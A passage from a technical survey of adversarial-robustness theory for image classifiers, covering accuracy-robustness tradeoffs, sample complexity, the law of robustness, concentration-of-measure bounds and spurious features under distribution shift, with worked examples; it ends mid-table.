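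They tested this on MNIST. An automatic procedure altered digits to look more like similar digits of another class, and one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results along with unaltered digits. An edit counted as successful when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic edits and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

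One of the models they examined came with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 was at least 87%. On 100 automatic edits within that budget, it gave the original test label 96% of the time, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. On the hand-made edits it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof contains no error. It guarantees that the answer will not change, and at this budget people's answers often do. (The class distances point the same way, since twice 0.4 is more than the 0.737 that separates the closest training digits.)

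The 12% accuracy shows only that the certificate covers many pictures for which the certified answer is wrong. It doesn't estimate accuracy on typical inputs, because the edits were made by hand to change the digit. Models with adversarial training also did worse than an undefended network on the successful edits, and the effect grew with the training budget. Even training budgets below 0.1 made models more vulnerable, although the test edits were larger than 0.1.

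Tramèr and colleagues use a modified version of the weak-feature model to explain why so much stability does not damage ordinary test accuracy. One feature, with value $\pm 1/2$, determines the true label. Another, with value $\pm 1$, agrees with it in the cleaned-up training data but hardly at all elsewhere. A classifier that uses only the larger feature is accurate on the test set and stable against perturbations of nearly 1, which are large enough to reverse the true label. The number of bright pixels in MNIST is a feature of this kind, since it is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that dataset but would be a poor one among digits in general. The most stable feature was a reliable guide to the label in the original model but is spurious in this one, so stability alone is not evidence that a classifier uses the right features.

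For photographs, the problem appears at larger budgets than researchers normally use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which l-infinity changes of 25/255, about three times the standard 8/255, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they cite a pattern of size 16/255, four times the standard 4/255, that can make a cat look like a shower curtain. There is little reason to think that the true label often changes at the standard budgets, so excessive invariance cannot explain most of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

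### From the proofs to photographs

The bound of Tsipras and colleagues still holds for its own distribution despite these replies. If a perturbed input keeps the original's label, accuracy and robustness conflict on that distribution, even with unlimited data. This disproves the general claim that a good enough learner can always have both. None of the replies shows that photographs avoid this conflict, and nobody has proved that photographs resemble that distribution.

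Human vision limits how severe the conflict between accuracy and stability could be. People are hardly affected by changes of 8/255, so a stable and correct answer exists for any picture that people label correctly. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile features that people ignore. If so, an unavoidable conflict for changes of this size would be confined to the pictures that networks label correctly and people do not. On CIFAR-10 these are likely to be a few percent of pictures at most, which is less than the accuracy usually lost through adversarial training.

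Tsipras and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against several budgets and compared them with an ordinary network at 92.2% clean accuracy. The loss was 2.6 points at a budget of 2/255, 5.7 points at 4/255 and 12.6 points at 8/255. It slightly more than doubled each time the budget doubled, whereas under the $\varepsilon^2$ law for Gaussian classes it would quadruple. Photographs may not resemble Gaussian classes, and these budgets may be too large for the law to apply. But the comparison also assumes that training found the best robust function, which is doubtful. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training pictures correctly and 83.5% of the test pictures, and under attack the gap between training and test accuracy was about 50 points. An optimal function for the distribution would show almost no such gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust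 Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. Much of the loss in clean accuracy therefore probably comes from learning from only 50,000 pictures, a limitation excluded from proofs that assume a fully known distribution.

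## Proofs about limited data, model size and dimension

Accuracy and stability can also conflict even when a single function has both, because the training set is finite. Many functions fit the training examples equally well, and training may produce one that is less stable or less accurate than the best of them.

### One example for accuracy, many for stability

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two Gaussian classes with means $+\theta$ and $-\theta$. The vector $\theta$ has $d$ entries and length $\sqrt d$, and each feature has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For example, if $d=10{,}000$, $\sigma=6$ and every entry of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, a single feature predicts the correct label only 57% of the time.

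The learner does not know $\theta$. It receives one labelled example, multiplies the features by the label, and uses the resulting 10,000 numbers as weights $w$. To classify a new input, it takes the sign of the weighted sum of its features. These weights are a poor estimate of $\theta$, since each one is $+1$ or $-1$ plus noise six times as large. Even so, the classifier has about 99.7% clean accuracy. The noise in the weights is independent of the noise in the new input, so their products are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. The small agreement between the weights and the input adds up to about 10,000 over the 10,000 features, with a spread of about 3,650.

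An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25, a quarter of the distance from a class mean to zero, moves every feature against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by $0.25$ times the total absolute size of the weights, in which positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The noisy weights have an average absolute size of 4.85, so the sum falls by about 12,100, more than its starting value of 10,000. Robust accuracy is about 28%.

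Using $\theta$ itself as the weights gives a stable function. The attack removes only 2,500 from a sum of 10,000 whose spread is 600, so robust accuracy is practically 100%. The learner can approach this accuracy by averaging more examples, which reduces the noise in the weights. Robust accuracy is about 69% with two examples and about 99% with five.

The gap grows with dimension. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one example always suffices for 99% clean accuracy. They proved that averaging reaches 99% robust accuracy with a number of examples of order

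$$n \sim \varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

for budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. In the numerical case, with a million features and $\sigma=19$, the learner needs about 15 examples to reach even 50% robust accuracy. With 100 million features and $\sigma=60$ it needs about 150. One example still gives 99.7% clean accuracy in both cases.

A different learning algorithm could not do much better. If $\theta$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of about 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label. A few noisy examples carry little information about each entry of $\theta$, so the best estimate of each entry is close to zero. Given those examples, the two classes look like two clouds centred at plus and minus the estimate of $\theta$. The attacker can compute the same estimate and shift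 both clouds to a common centre, which makes them indistinguishable. This shift is small because the estimate is close to zero. The attack applies one fixed shift to each class, so Schmidt and colleagues note that the bound also covers a worst-case change of distribution by someone who has never seen the classifier.

In this setting, a learner can become more robust without giving up clean accuracy. When the entries of $\theta$ have equal size, the same weights are best for both clean and robust accuracy, and more averaging improves both. The theorem therefore explains why robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy when data are scarce, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

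The separation also depends on the distribution. In a second model, every feature is exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed for robustness. The same layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

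Robust learning is far harder without any assumption about the distribution. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) considers inputs made of bits and an attacker who may flip one of them. A prediction on an altered input is correct if it matches the label that the true rule gives that input. Suppose the true rule is either "answer with the first bit" or "answer with the second bit", and the two bits are equal in every example. No amount of data can distinguish these rules, yet they disagree once one of the two bits is flipped, so any learned rule fails badly for at least one of them. The paper extends this argument to every non-trivial class of rules, showing that a number of examples polynomial in the input size is never enough for all distributions. Any proof that more photographs will help must therefore assume something about the distribution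 of photographs.

### How correctly labelled examples can raise the clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found a setting where training for stability reduces clean accuracy even though a perfect function exists. They studied linear regression without noise, where the target is an exact weighted sum of the features. The model is overparameterised (it has more weights than training examples), so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Training picks the set with the smallest Euclidean length.

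Here is a small version of their three-feature example. The true rule is

$$y = 2x_1 + 0x_2 + x_3$$

and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. The shortest weights that fit it are $(0,0,1)$. Now add a perturbed copy of the input, $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.8)$. Its true target is $0.2+0.8=1$, so the perturbation has preserved the label. Fitting both examples requires the first two weights to sum to 2, and the shortest way to do that is to split the total evenly, giving $(1,1,1)$. These weights no longer react to the perturbation at all.

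Whether they predict better depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10. The mean squared error on clean inputs is then

$$(w_1-2)^2 + 10\,w_2^2$$

because the third weight is always right. The original weights have an error of 4 and the new ones an error of 11. The extra example is correct and consistent with the true rule, but it made the model worse. It revealed that the first two weights sum to 2 without revealing how to divide that total, and the preference for short weights gave half of it to the feature where mistakes cost the most.

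If both features had variance 1, the error would have fallen from 4 to 2. Raghunathan and colleagues proved more generally that augmentation cannot raise the clean error when all features are uncorrelated with equal variance, because the length that training minimises then matches the error it should minimise. They also proved that augmentation cannot raise the clean error when the examples together determine every weight, which is why the effect disappears with enough labelled data.

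Unlabelled data can remove it sooner. The procedure is called robust self-training.

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss and a loss that penalises instability under perturbation.

In the regression setting, the new model must fit the labelled data exactly, and its predictions must not change under the perturbation. Among the weights that satisfy both conditions, it uses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. The unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies much more than the first, though they contain no information about the true rule.

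| Training | Weights | Clean error | Stable under the perturbation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled example only | (0, 0, 1) | 4 | No |
| With the perturbed copy | (1, 1, 1) | 11 | Yes |
| Robust self-training | (1.82, 0.18, 1) | 0.36 | Yes |
| True rule | (2, 0, 1) | 0 | Yes |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model in this setting, and that its robust error equals its clean error. In their proof, the distance between two sets of weights is based on how much their predictions differ on the unlabelled inputs. The weights that meet the conditions form a flat surface that contains the true rule, and robust self-training picks the point on it nearest to the ordinary model. By Pythagoras's theorem, that point cannot be further from the true rule than the ordinary model is. In the example, the ordinary model's squared distance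 from the true rule is 4, and robust self-training removes 3.64 of this, leaving 0.36.

The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data and an exact linear rule. Neither holds for image networks, and their training does not simply minimise Euclidean length. The same mechanism still applies to them, because requiring stability narrows the candidate functions without identifying the right one, and the training procedure's built-in bias selects among those that remain, sometimes badly. In the theorem's setting, the conflict disappears once the data determine the function, whereas in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues it persists even with unlimited data.

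### The law of robustness

The size of the model matters as well as the number of examples. To measure stability, theorists often use the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's output can change. It is the smallest $L$ for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all inputs } x, x'$$

Suppose the sign of a model's output gives the label, and the output is near $+1$ for one class and near $-1$ for the other. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ in l2, an input with output $+1$ keeps its label under any change shorter than $1/L$, so a smaller $L$ guarantees this for larger changes.

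Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples of $d$ numbers each, scaled so that two typical inputs are about 1 apart. The labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If the model's squared error on the training data is below the noise level by some amount $\gamma$, then with high probability

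$$L\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ hides constants and logarithms. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers, so $nd$ is about 154 million. Leaving out the hidden factors and $\gamma/\sigma$, a model with 50,000 parameters, one per image, has a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. With 1.5 million parameters the bound is 10, and with 154 million it is 1. Memorising noisy labels smoothly therefore takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely memorising them.

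The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, so any such function is nearly constant on most inputs when $d$ is large. Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures. The function's output can't be near $+1$ on a fair share of inputs and near $-1$ on another fair share. One of the two regions has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$, so the chance that the function fits $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms. For at least one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law. The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function that places a smooth bump at each training input needs only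 $n(d+1)$ parameters and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1.

The numbers above show how the bound scales but not its true size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. Where the simplified formula gives 10, the proved bound is below 0.02 for inputs with an isoperimetry constant of 1, which is too small to rule anything out. The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a large Lipschitz constant does not prove that the function is steep near any real photograph.

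The law also depends on the model fitting the training data below the noise level. If the labels had no noise, a small smooth function might fit them perfectly. Even with noisy labels, the law does not apply if training stops before the model memorises the errors, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which stopping adversarial training early helped.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" tentatively applies its law to real data, with many caveats. It suggests that good robust models for ImageNet might need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, when the networks then trained for robustness had $10^8$ to $10^9$. This estimate depends heavily on the effective dimension, the number of directions in which images really vary. The paper takes this to be a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 numbers in an image. Another estimate it cites is about 40, which would require only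 about $6\times10^8$ parameters for the paper's count of 14 million images, and networks of that size already existed. That count is for the full ImageNet collection, whereas the standard 1,000-class version has about 1.3 million training images. The law gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, but not a reliable estimate of how large they need to be.

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robust test error an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards solving it. Let $E$ be a model's squared error on its clean training data and $\rho$ the size of an l2 perturbation. They proved

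$$\text{robust test loss}-\text{robust training loss}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{E}+L\rho\big)^2$$

No function can have a test loss below $\sigma^2$, because the noise in new labels is unpredictable. On the training data, a smooth function that fits the clean examples well must also fit their perturbed copies fairly well. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $E=0.09$ and $L\rho=0.1$, the test loss exceeds the loss on perturbed training examples by at least 0.09. A model that memorises noise will therefore look more robust in training than it is on new data.

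The guaranteed gap grows as $L$ falls because a smaller $L$ lowers the robust training loss, while the part of the bound on the test loss stays at $\sigma^2$. The inequality therefore does not show that a smoother model does worse on new data.

More and colleagues then derived two lower bounds on $L$. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound has order $n^{1/d}$, as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which drops the assumption of isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, so this bound barely depends on the number of images. For functions with low robust loss, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and on a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but it is uninformative for CIFAR-10 unless an unspecified constant is below about 0.5. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, and the researchers ran no experiments. There is therefore still no proof that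 a larger model leads to a lower robust test error.

### When most points lie close to an error

Some theorems would rule out any improvement from more data or larger models. They rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of points in a high-dimensional space to crowd near the boundary of any large region. For example, a narrow band around the equator covers a small part of an ordinary globe's surface, but nearly all the surface of a sphere in thousands of dimensions.

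Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this to bound the robustness of every classifier on a sphere of radius 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. A random point from that class is misclassified, or lies within $\varepsilon$ of a point with a different predicted label, with probability at least

$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

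where $V$ is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere. Suppose two classes each fill half of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions evenly, so $V=2$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, at least 97% of points are misclassified or within reach of the other label, although two random points are typically 1.4 apart. The theorem holds even for a perfect classifier, because the true classes themselves meet close to nearly every point.

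Dohmatob (2019), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a related result that starts from the classifier's errors. It covers Gaussian classes and other distributions that satisfy a condition called Talagrand's transportation inequality. If $\sigma$ is the natural noise level in a class and $\mathrm{err}$ is the classifier's error rate on it, the critical distance is

$$\varepsilon^* = \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1/\mathrm{err})}$$

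Beyond $\varepsilon^*$, the upper limit on robust accuracy falls rapidly, and at $2\varepsilon^*$ robust accuracy is no higher than the original error rate. For a classifier with 1% error, $\varepsilon^*$ is $3.0\sigma$, so a perturbation of about $6.1\sigma$ reduces accuracy from 99% to at most 1%. This perturbation is comparatively small, since a typical point of a Gaussian class in 3,072 dimensions is $55\sigma$ from the class mean. Reducing the classifier's error helps very little, because a hundredfold cut, to 0.01%, only raises $\varepsilon^*$ to $4.3\sigma$.

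These distances are Euclidean. Dohmatob's version for l-infinity attacks, where the critical distance is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, is wrong. A counterexample is a Gaussian class with a classifier that errs only when the first feature is more than $2.33\sigma$ above its mean, which happens 1% of the time. According to the l-infinity version, a budget of $0.11\sigma$ per feature in 3,072 dimensions should reduce robust accuracy to 1%. But the attacker can only move the first feature by $0.11\sigma$, so robust accuracy stays near 98.7%. The proof assumes that a short Euclidean step can always be spread evenly over the features, which is impossible when only one of them matters.

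For images there is a more basic difficulty. Shafahi and colleagues also treated the cube of all possible pictures, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their l2 bound on the share of a class that is both correctly classified and out of the attacker's reach is

$$U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class. If two classes each filled half the cube evenly, $U$ would be 2, and at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 at most 13% of pictures would be safe. But photographs occupy a minute part of the cube, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Suppose that knowing the rest of a picture narrows each of its 3,072 numbers to a tenth of its range. Then $U$ is about $10^{3072}$, and the bound gives no information until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 33, more than 60 times the usual budget. For l-infinity attacks at 8/255 the bound is empty even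 when $U=1$.

Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this escape and show that high dimension alone does not make images vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a block of four identical pixels quadruples the image's dimension. It doubles both the l2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier and the l2 norm of the image, so their ratio stays the same. They argue that image complexity matters more, and found CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits of almost the same dimension (3,072 numbers per CIFAR-10 image against 3,136 per digit), even after adversarial training. The comparison is suggestive, but it cannot separate a limit on all classifiers from the difficulty of training good ones on CIFAR-10.

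*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar objection about geometry. Concentration arguments assume that most points of a class are near the edge of its region, so they fail if natural images are well inside it. The stability of human vision suggests that natural images are well inside. Schmidt and colleagues note that an earlier theorem of this type, by Fawzi and colleagues, applies to any classifier, including a person. If such a theorem ruled out the stability of human vision, its assumptions would have to be false for photographs.

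Dohmatob found that the accuracy of an MNIST network fell abruptly from 98% on clean data as the l-infinity budget grew, and took this as a sign that the theory might apply to real data. However, the network had no adversarial training, and other networks reach about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST against large l-infinity perturbations. A sudden fall in one ordinary network is therefore not evidence of a limit on all networks.

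### Predictions that an experiment could check

If limited data causes the conflict, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained networks should shrink as the labelled training set grows. If photographs resemble the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues studied, the gap should level off above zero. The experiment needs to measure the gap at many training set sizes, because comparing only two could mislead. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, against a weak attacker, the gap can widen with more data before it closes.

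Extra unlabelled images should also narrow the gap, as long as they come from nearly the same distribution as the labelled ones and the ordinary network receives them too. On CIFAR-10, giving both networks 500,000 unlabelled images reduced the drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6, and raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD from 45.8% to 58.5%.

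The third prediction is that larger networks should narrow the gap on a fixed training set. The law of robustness makes this plausible for networks that fit noisy labels closely, but does not guarantee it for test accuracy. The law also suggests that data and network size should grow together, because $\sqrt{nd/p}$ rises when $n$ grows and $p$ does not. Training a small network on millions of extra images might therefore bring little improvement, even if the same data would be sufficient for a larger network.

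## Theory of attacks and distribution shift together

The proofs so far compare clean and robust accuracy on a single distribution. Once the distribution can change, it also matters whether the features that withstand an attack stay reliable on the new one. An attack budget limits how far each feature can move, so features with large values are hard to corrupt. But such a feature may well be spurious, like the lake behind a bird, which usually covers far more of the picture than the beak does.

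### Core and spurious features in a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied this problem in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. The target is

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W$$

Here the feature vector $X$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and $W$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. The true weights $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ are zero for every spurious feature, so only core features are used to generate the target $Y$. Spurious features are correlated with the core features and therefore with $Y$, but they add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known.

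A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$, and an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ to make the squared error as large as possible. Moayeri and colleagues proved that the expected loss under this attack is

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The symbols have these meanings.

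- $\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^T\Sigma(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2$ is the model's mean squared error on clean inputs.
- $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36$ are constants.
- $\|\theta\|_q$ is the dual norm of the weights, with $1/p+1/q=1$. It is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the prediction.

The derivation is short. The attacker can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and chooses the direction that adds to the existing error. The squared error therefore becomes

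$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The clean error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_\theta$, so its average absolute value is $c_1\sigma_\theta$. Expanding the square and averaging gives $\sigma_\theta^2+2c_1\varepsilon\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2$, which rearranges into the formula.

Adversarial training therefore balances clean error against the dual norm of the weights, which depends on the attack. An l1 attacker does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is that absolute weight. For an l2 attacker, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by $\varepsilon$ at once, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

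In a small example, one core feature and one spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The target is the core feature plus noise of variance 0.25, and the budget is 0.5. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that divides its weight equally between the two.

| Attack | Loss with core feature only, weights (1, 0) | Loss with weight divided, weights (½, ½) |
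|---|---|---|
| l1 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| l2 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| l-infinity | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| l-infinity, with the spurious feature three times as large | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Dividing the weight between two features helps against l1 and l2 attacks because the attacker must spread the budget over both. It raises the mean squared error on clean inputs only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.30. If the correlation then disappears, the divided model's error rises to 0.75, while the undivided model's stays at 0.25.

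Splitting the weight between the two features gives no protection against an l-infinity attack, because the attacker can perturb the second feature without perturbing the first any less. Splitting does help when the spurious feature is three times as large, because that feature then needs only a third of the weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction. The weights become ½ and 1/6, and the attacker's effect falls by a third.

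For l2 attacks, the result holds generally in this two-feature model. The loss increases with both the clean error and the length of the weights, so its minimum is a solution of ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights. With correlation $\rho$ and a penalty $\lambda>0$, the weights are in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{spurious weight}}{\text{core weight}}=\frac{\lambda\rho}{1+\lambda-\rho^2}$$

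This ratio is zero without an attack, and it grows with the penalty towards $\rho$.

Moayeri and colleagues simulated larger cases, with two core features and three spurious ones. They measured reliance on the spurious features as those features' share of the squared weights. For l1 and l2 attacks, this share rose with the attack budget. Under l1 attacks it levelled off at 60%, the proportion of features that were spurious, because an l1 attack acts as a penalty on the largest weight, which favours equal weights. For l-infinity attacks, the model did not rely on the spurious features until the researchers scaled those features up.

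This measure depends on the units of the features. In the illustration, tripling the spurious feature's values reduces its share of the squared weight from a half to a tenth, although the two models make identical predictions. A feature can therefore have a small share even if the model relies on it heavily.

The rule that l-infinity training uses spurious features only when their scale is larger also has exceptions. Under an l-infinity attack, training gives weight first to the feature with the highest covariance with the target. With a single core feature of variance 1, a spurious feature of scale $k$ gains weight only if $k\rho>1$, which requires a larger scale. But suppose the target is the sum of two independent core features, and a spurious feature has a correlation of 0.9 with that sum. If all three features have variance 1, the spurious feature's covariance with the target is 1.27,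 against 1 for each core feature, so for some attack budgets training gives it weight even though its scale is no larger. A background that correlates with the sum of several core features could gain weight in this way.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the effect of a shift by adding random noise to the coefficients that generate the spurious features. They compared a model restricted to core features with one that used all features, and the loss of the unrestricted model was consistently more sensitive to the noise. The noise weakens the correlations but also makes the spurious features more variable. Both effects raise the loss of any model that uses those features, so the simulation cannot show how much of the increase comes from the weaker correlations.

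A more serious limitation is that the theory assumes unlimited data. Ordinary training then finds $\theta^{\text{opt}}$, which gives spurious features no weight, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them or leave it at zero. But ordinary training already makes image networks depend on backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues tested ImageNet networks, l-infinity training sometimes seemed to reduce that dependence, and they acknowledge that their theory does not explain this.

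### When l-infinity perturbations reduce spurious reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a classification model in which ordinary training does use the spurious feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_1$, so its mean always indicates the right label, but noise causes errors. The spurious feature has mean $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise. The bias strength $\zeta$ is 0.95 in a dataset like Waterbirds and 0.5 in the balanced test distribution.

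The analysis also depends on how easily each feature separates its two values. For feature $n$ with covariance $\Sigma_n$, the separability is

$$m_n=\mu_n^T\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$$

For a one-dimensional feature with variance 1, this is the square of the mean. A core feature with mean 1 gives the right label 84% of the time by itself, and one with mean 2 does so 98% of the time.

The most accurate linear classifier on clean training data uses weights $\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1$ and $\tau\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2$, where $\tau$ satisfies

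$$\tau=\tanh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{\tau m_1m_2}{m_1+\tau^2m_2}\Big)$$

With no bias, $\tau=0$ and the classifier does not use the spurious feature. Any bias above 0.5 makes $\tau$ positive, because the spurious feature helps correct errors caused by noise in the core feature.

Standard adversarial training is hard to analyse because the weights and the perturbations keep changing in response to each other. Wang and colleagues replaced it with a two-stage proxy.

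1. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the clean training distribution.
2. Perturb every training input once, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean, balanced test data.

When each feature is a single number with variance 1, an l-infinity perturbation lowers the core mean from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1-\varepsilon$. The second classifier's weights are then in the ratio $\mu_1-\varepsilon$ to $c\mu_2-\varepsilon$, where $c$ solves an equation similar to the one for $\tau$.

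The table below shows the effect, with accuracies calculated from these equations. The attack budget is 0.1 in l-infinity and 0.141 in l2, the conversion Wang and colleagues use to make the two attacks comparable.

| Core mean | Spurious mean | Bias $\zeta$ | Balanced accuracy after clean training | After l-infinity perturbations | After l2 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 83.1% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
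| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 96.4% | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 74.8% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 63.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% |

The top row shows moderate bias. The spurious feature points to the right label in 70% of examples and to the wrong one in 30%, so its average contribution is 0.4, compared with 1 for the core feature. An l-infinity attack subtracts 0.1 from each. That removes a quarter of the spurious feature's average but only a tenth of the core feature's, so training moves weight towards the core feature.

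Under strong bias, the spurious average is 90% of the spurious mean, and the outcome depends mainly on which mean is larger. If the core mean is 2 and the spurious mean is 1, the attack still removes a larger proportion of the spurious average. If the core mean is 1 and the spurious mean is 2, the attack mostly weakens the core feature, and the second classifier relies much more on the spurious feature.

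An l2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. In the moderate case, it subtracts 0.138 from the core feature and 0.030 from the spurious one, or 14% and 7% of their respective averages. The core feature loses more because the first classifier gave it more weight. This agrees with the simulations by Wang and colleagues, in which l2 perturbations produced no consistent gains.

These regimes are compatible with the model of Moayeri and colleagues. In both, l-infinity training favours a spurious feature that is large compared with the core one. The new result is that reliance on the spurious feature can fall when that feature is small or only moderately biased, because there is some reliance to remove. The gains in the table are at most 0.3 points, while the worst loss is about five points. The gains would be roughly a tenth as large at a budget of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues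 used when plotting their theoretical results.

Separability alone does not generally determine which feature survives an attack. Multiplying a feature and its noise by three leaves its separability $m_n$ unchanged but makes the feature three times harder for an attacker with a fixed budget to corrupt. The plotted results set every variance to 1, so in those results a more separable feature is also a larger one.

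The proxy leaves out the repeated attacks on the model during adversarial training. The second classifier is never attacked, and the comparison doesn't include its robust accuracy. To test this simplification, Wang and colleagues ran standard adversarial training on synthetic data with two features and found the same pattern. For l-infinity attacks this agreement is weak evidence, because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights. As long as those signs stay the same, attacking again at every step produces the perturbation that the proxy already uses. In a deep network, the worst perturbation varies between images and changes throughout training.

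If the same reasoning applies to photographs, l-infinity training should do the most harm when a conspicuous background nearly always matches the class, as in Waterbirds, and could help slightly when the background matches less often. Testing this would require measuring the size and separability of the core and spurious features in photographs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, and they ran their experiments on synthetic features.

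### An example with three sources of information

Neither model includes the many weak features that Tsipras and colleagues used to separate clean from robust accuracy. The following example, with invented numbers, combines all three kinds of feature. The sources are independent given the label.

- The core feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the right label 85% of the time on every distribution.
- The spurious feature is also $+1$ or $-1$. It is right 95% of the time in training and 50% after the shift.
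- There are 100 weak features, each Gaussian with mean 0.3 times the label and variance 1. The shift does not affect them.

The attacker has an l-infinity budget of 0.6, twice the mean of the weak features. As in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, this is enough to reverse all the weak features but not to change the sign of the other two.

| Source used alone | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the shift | Robust accuracy |
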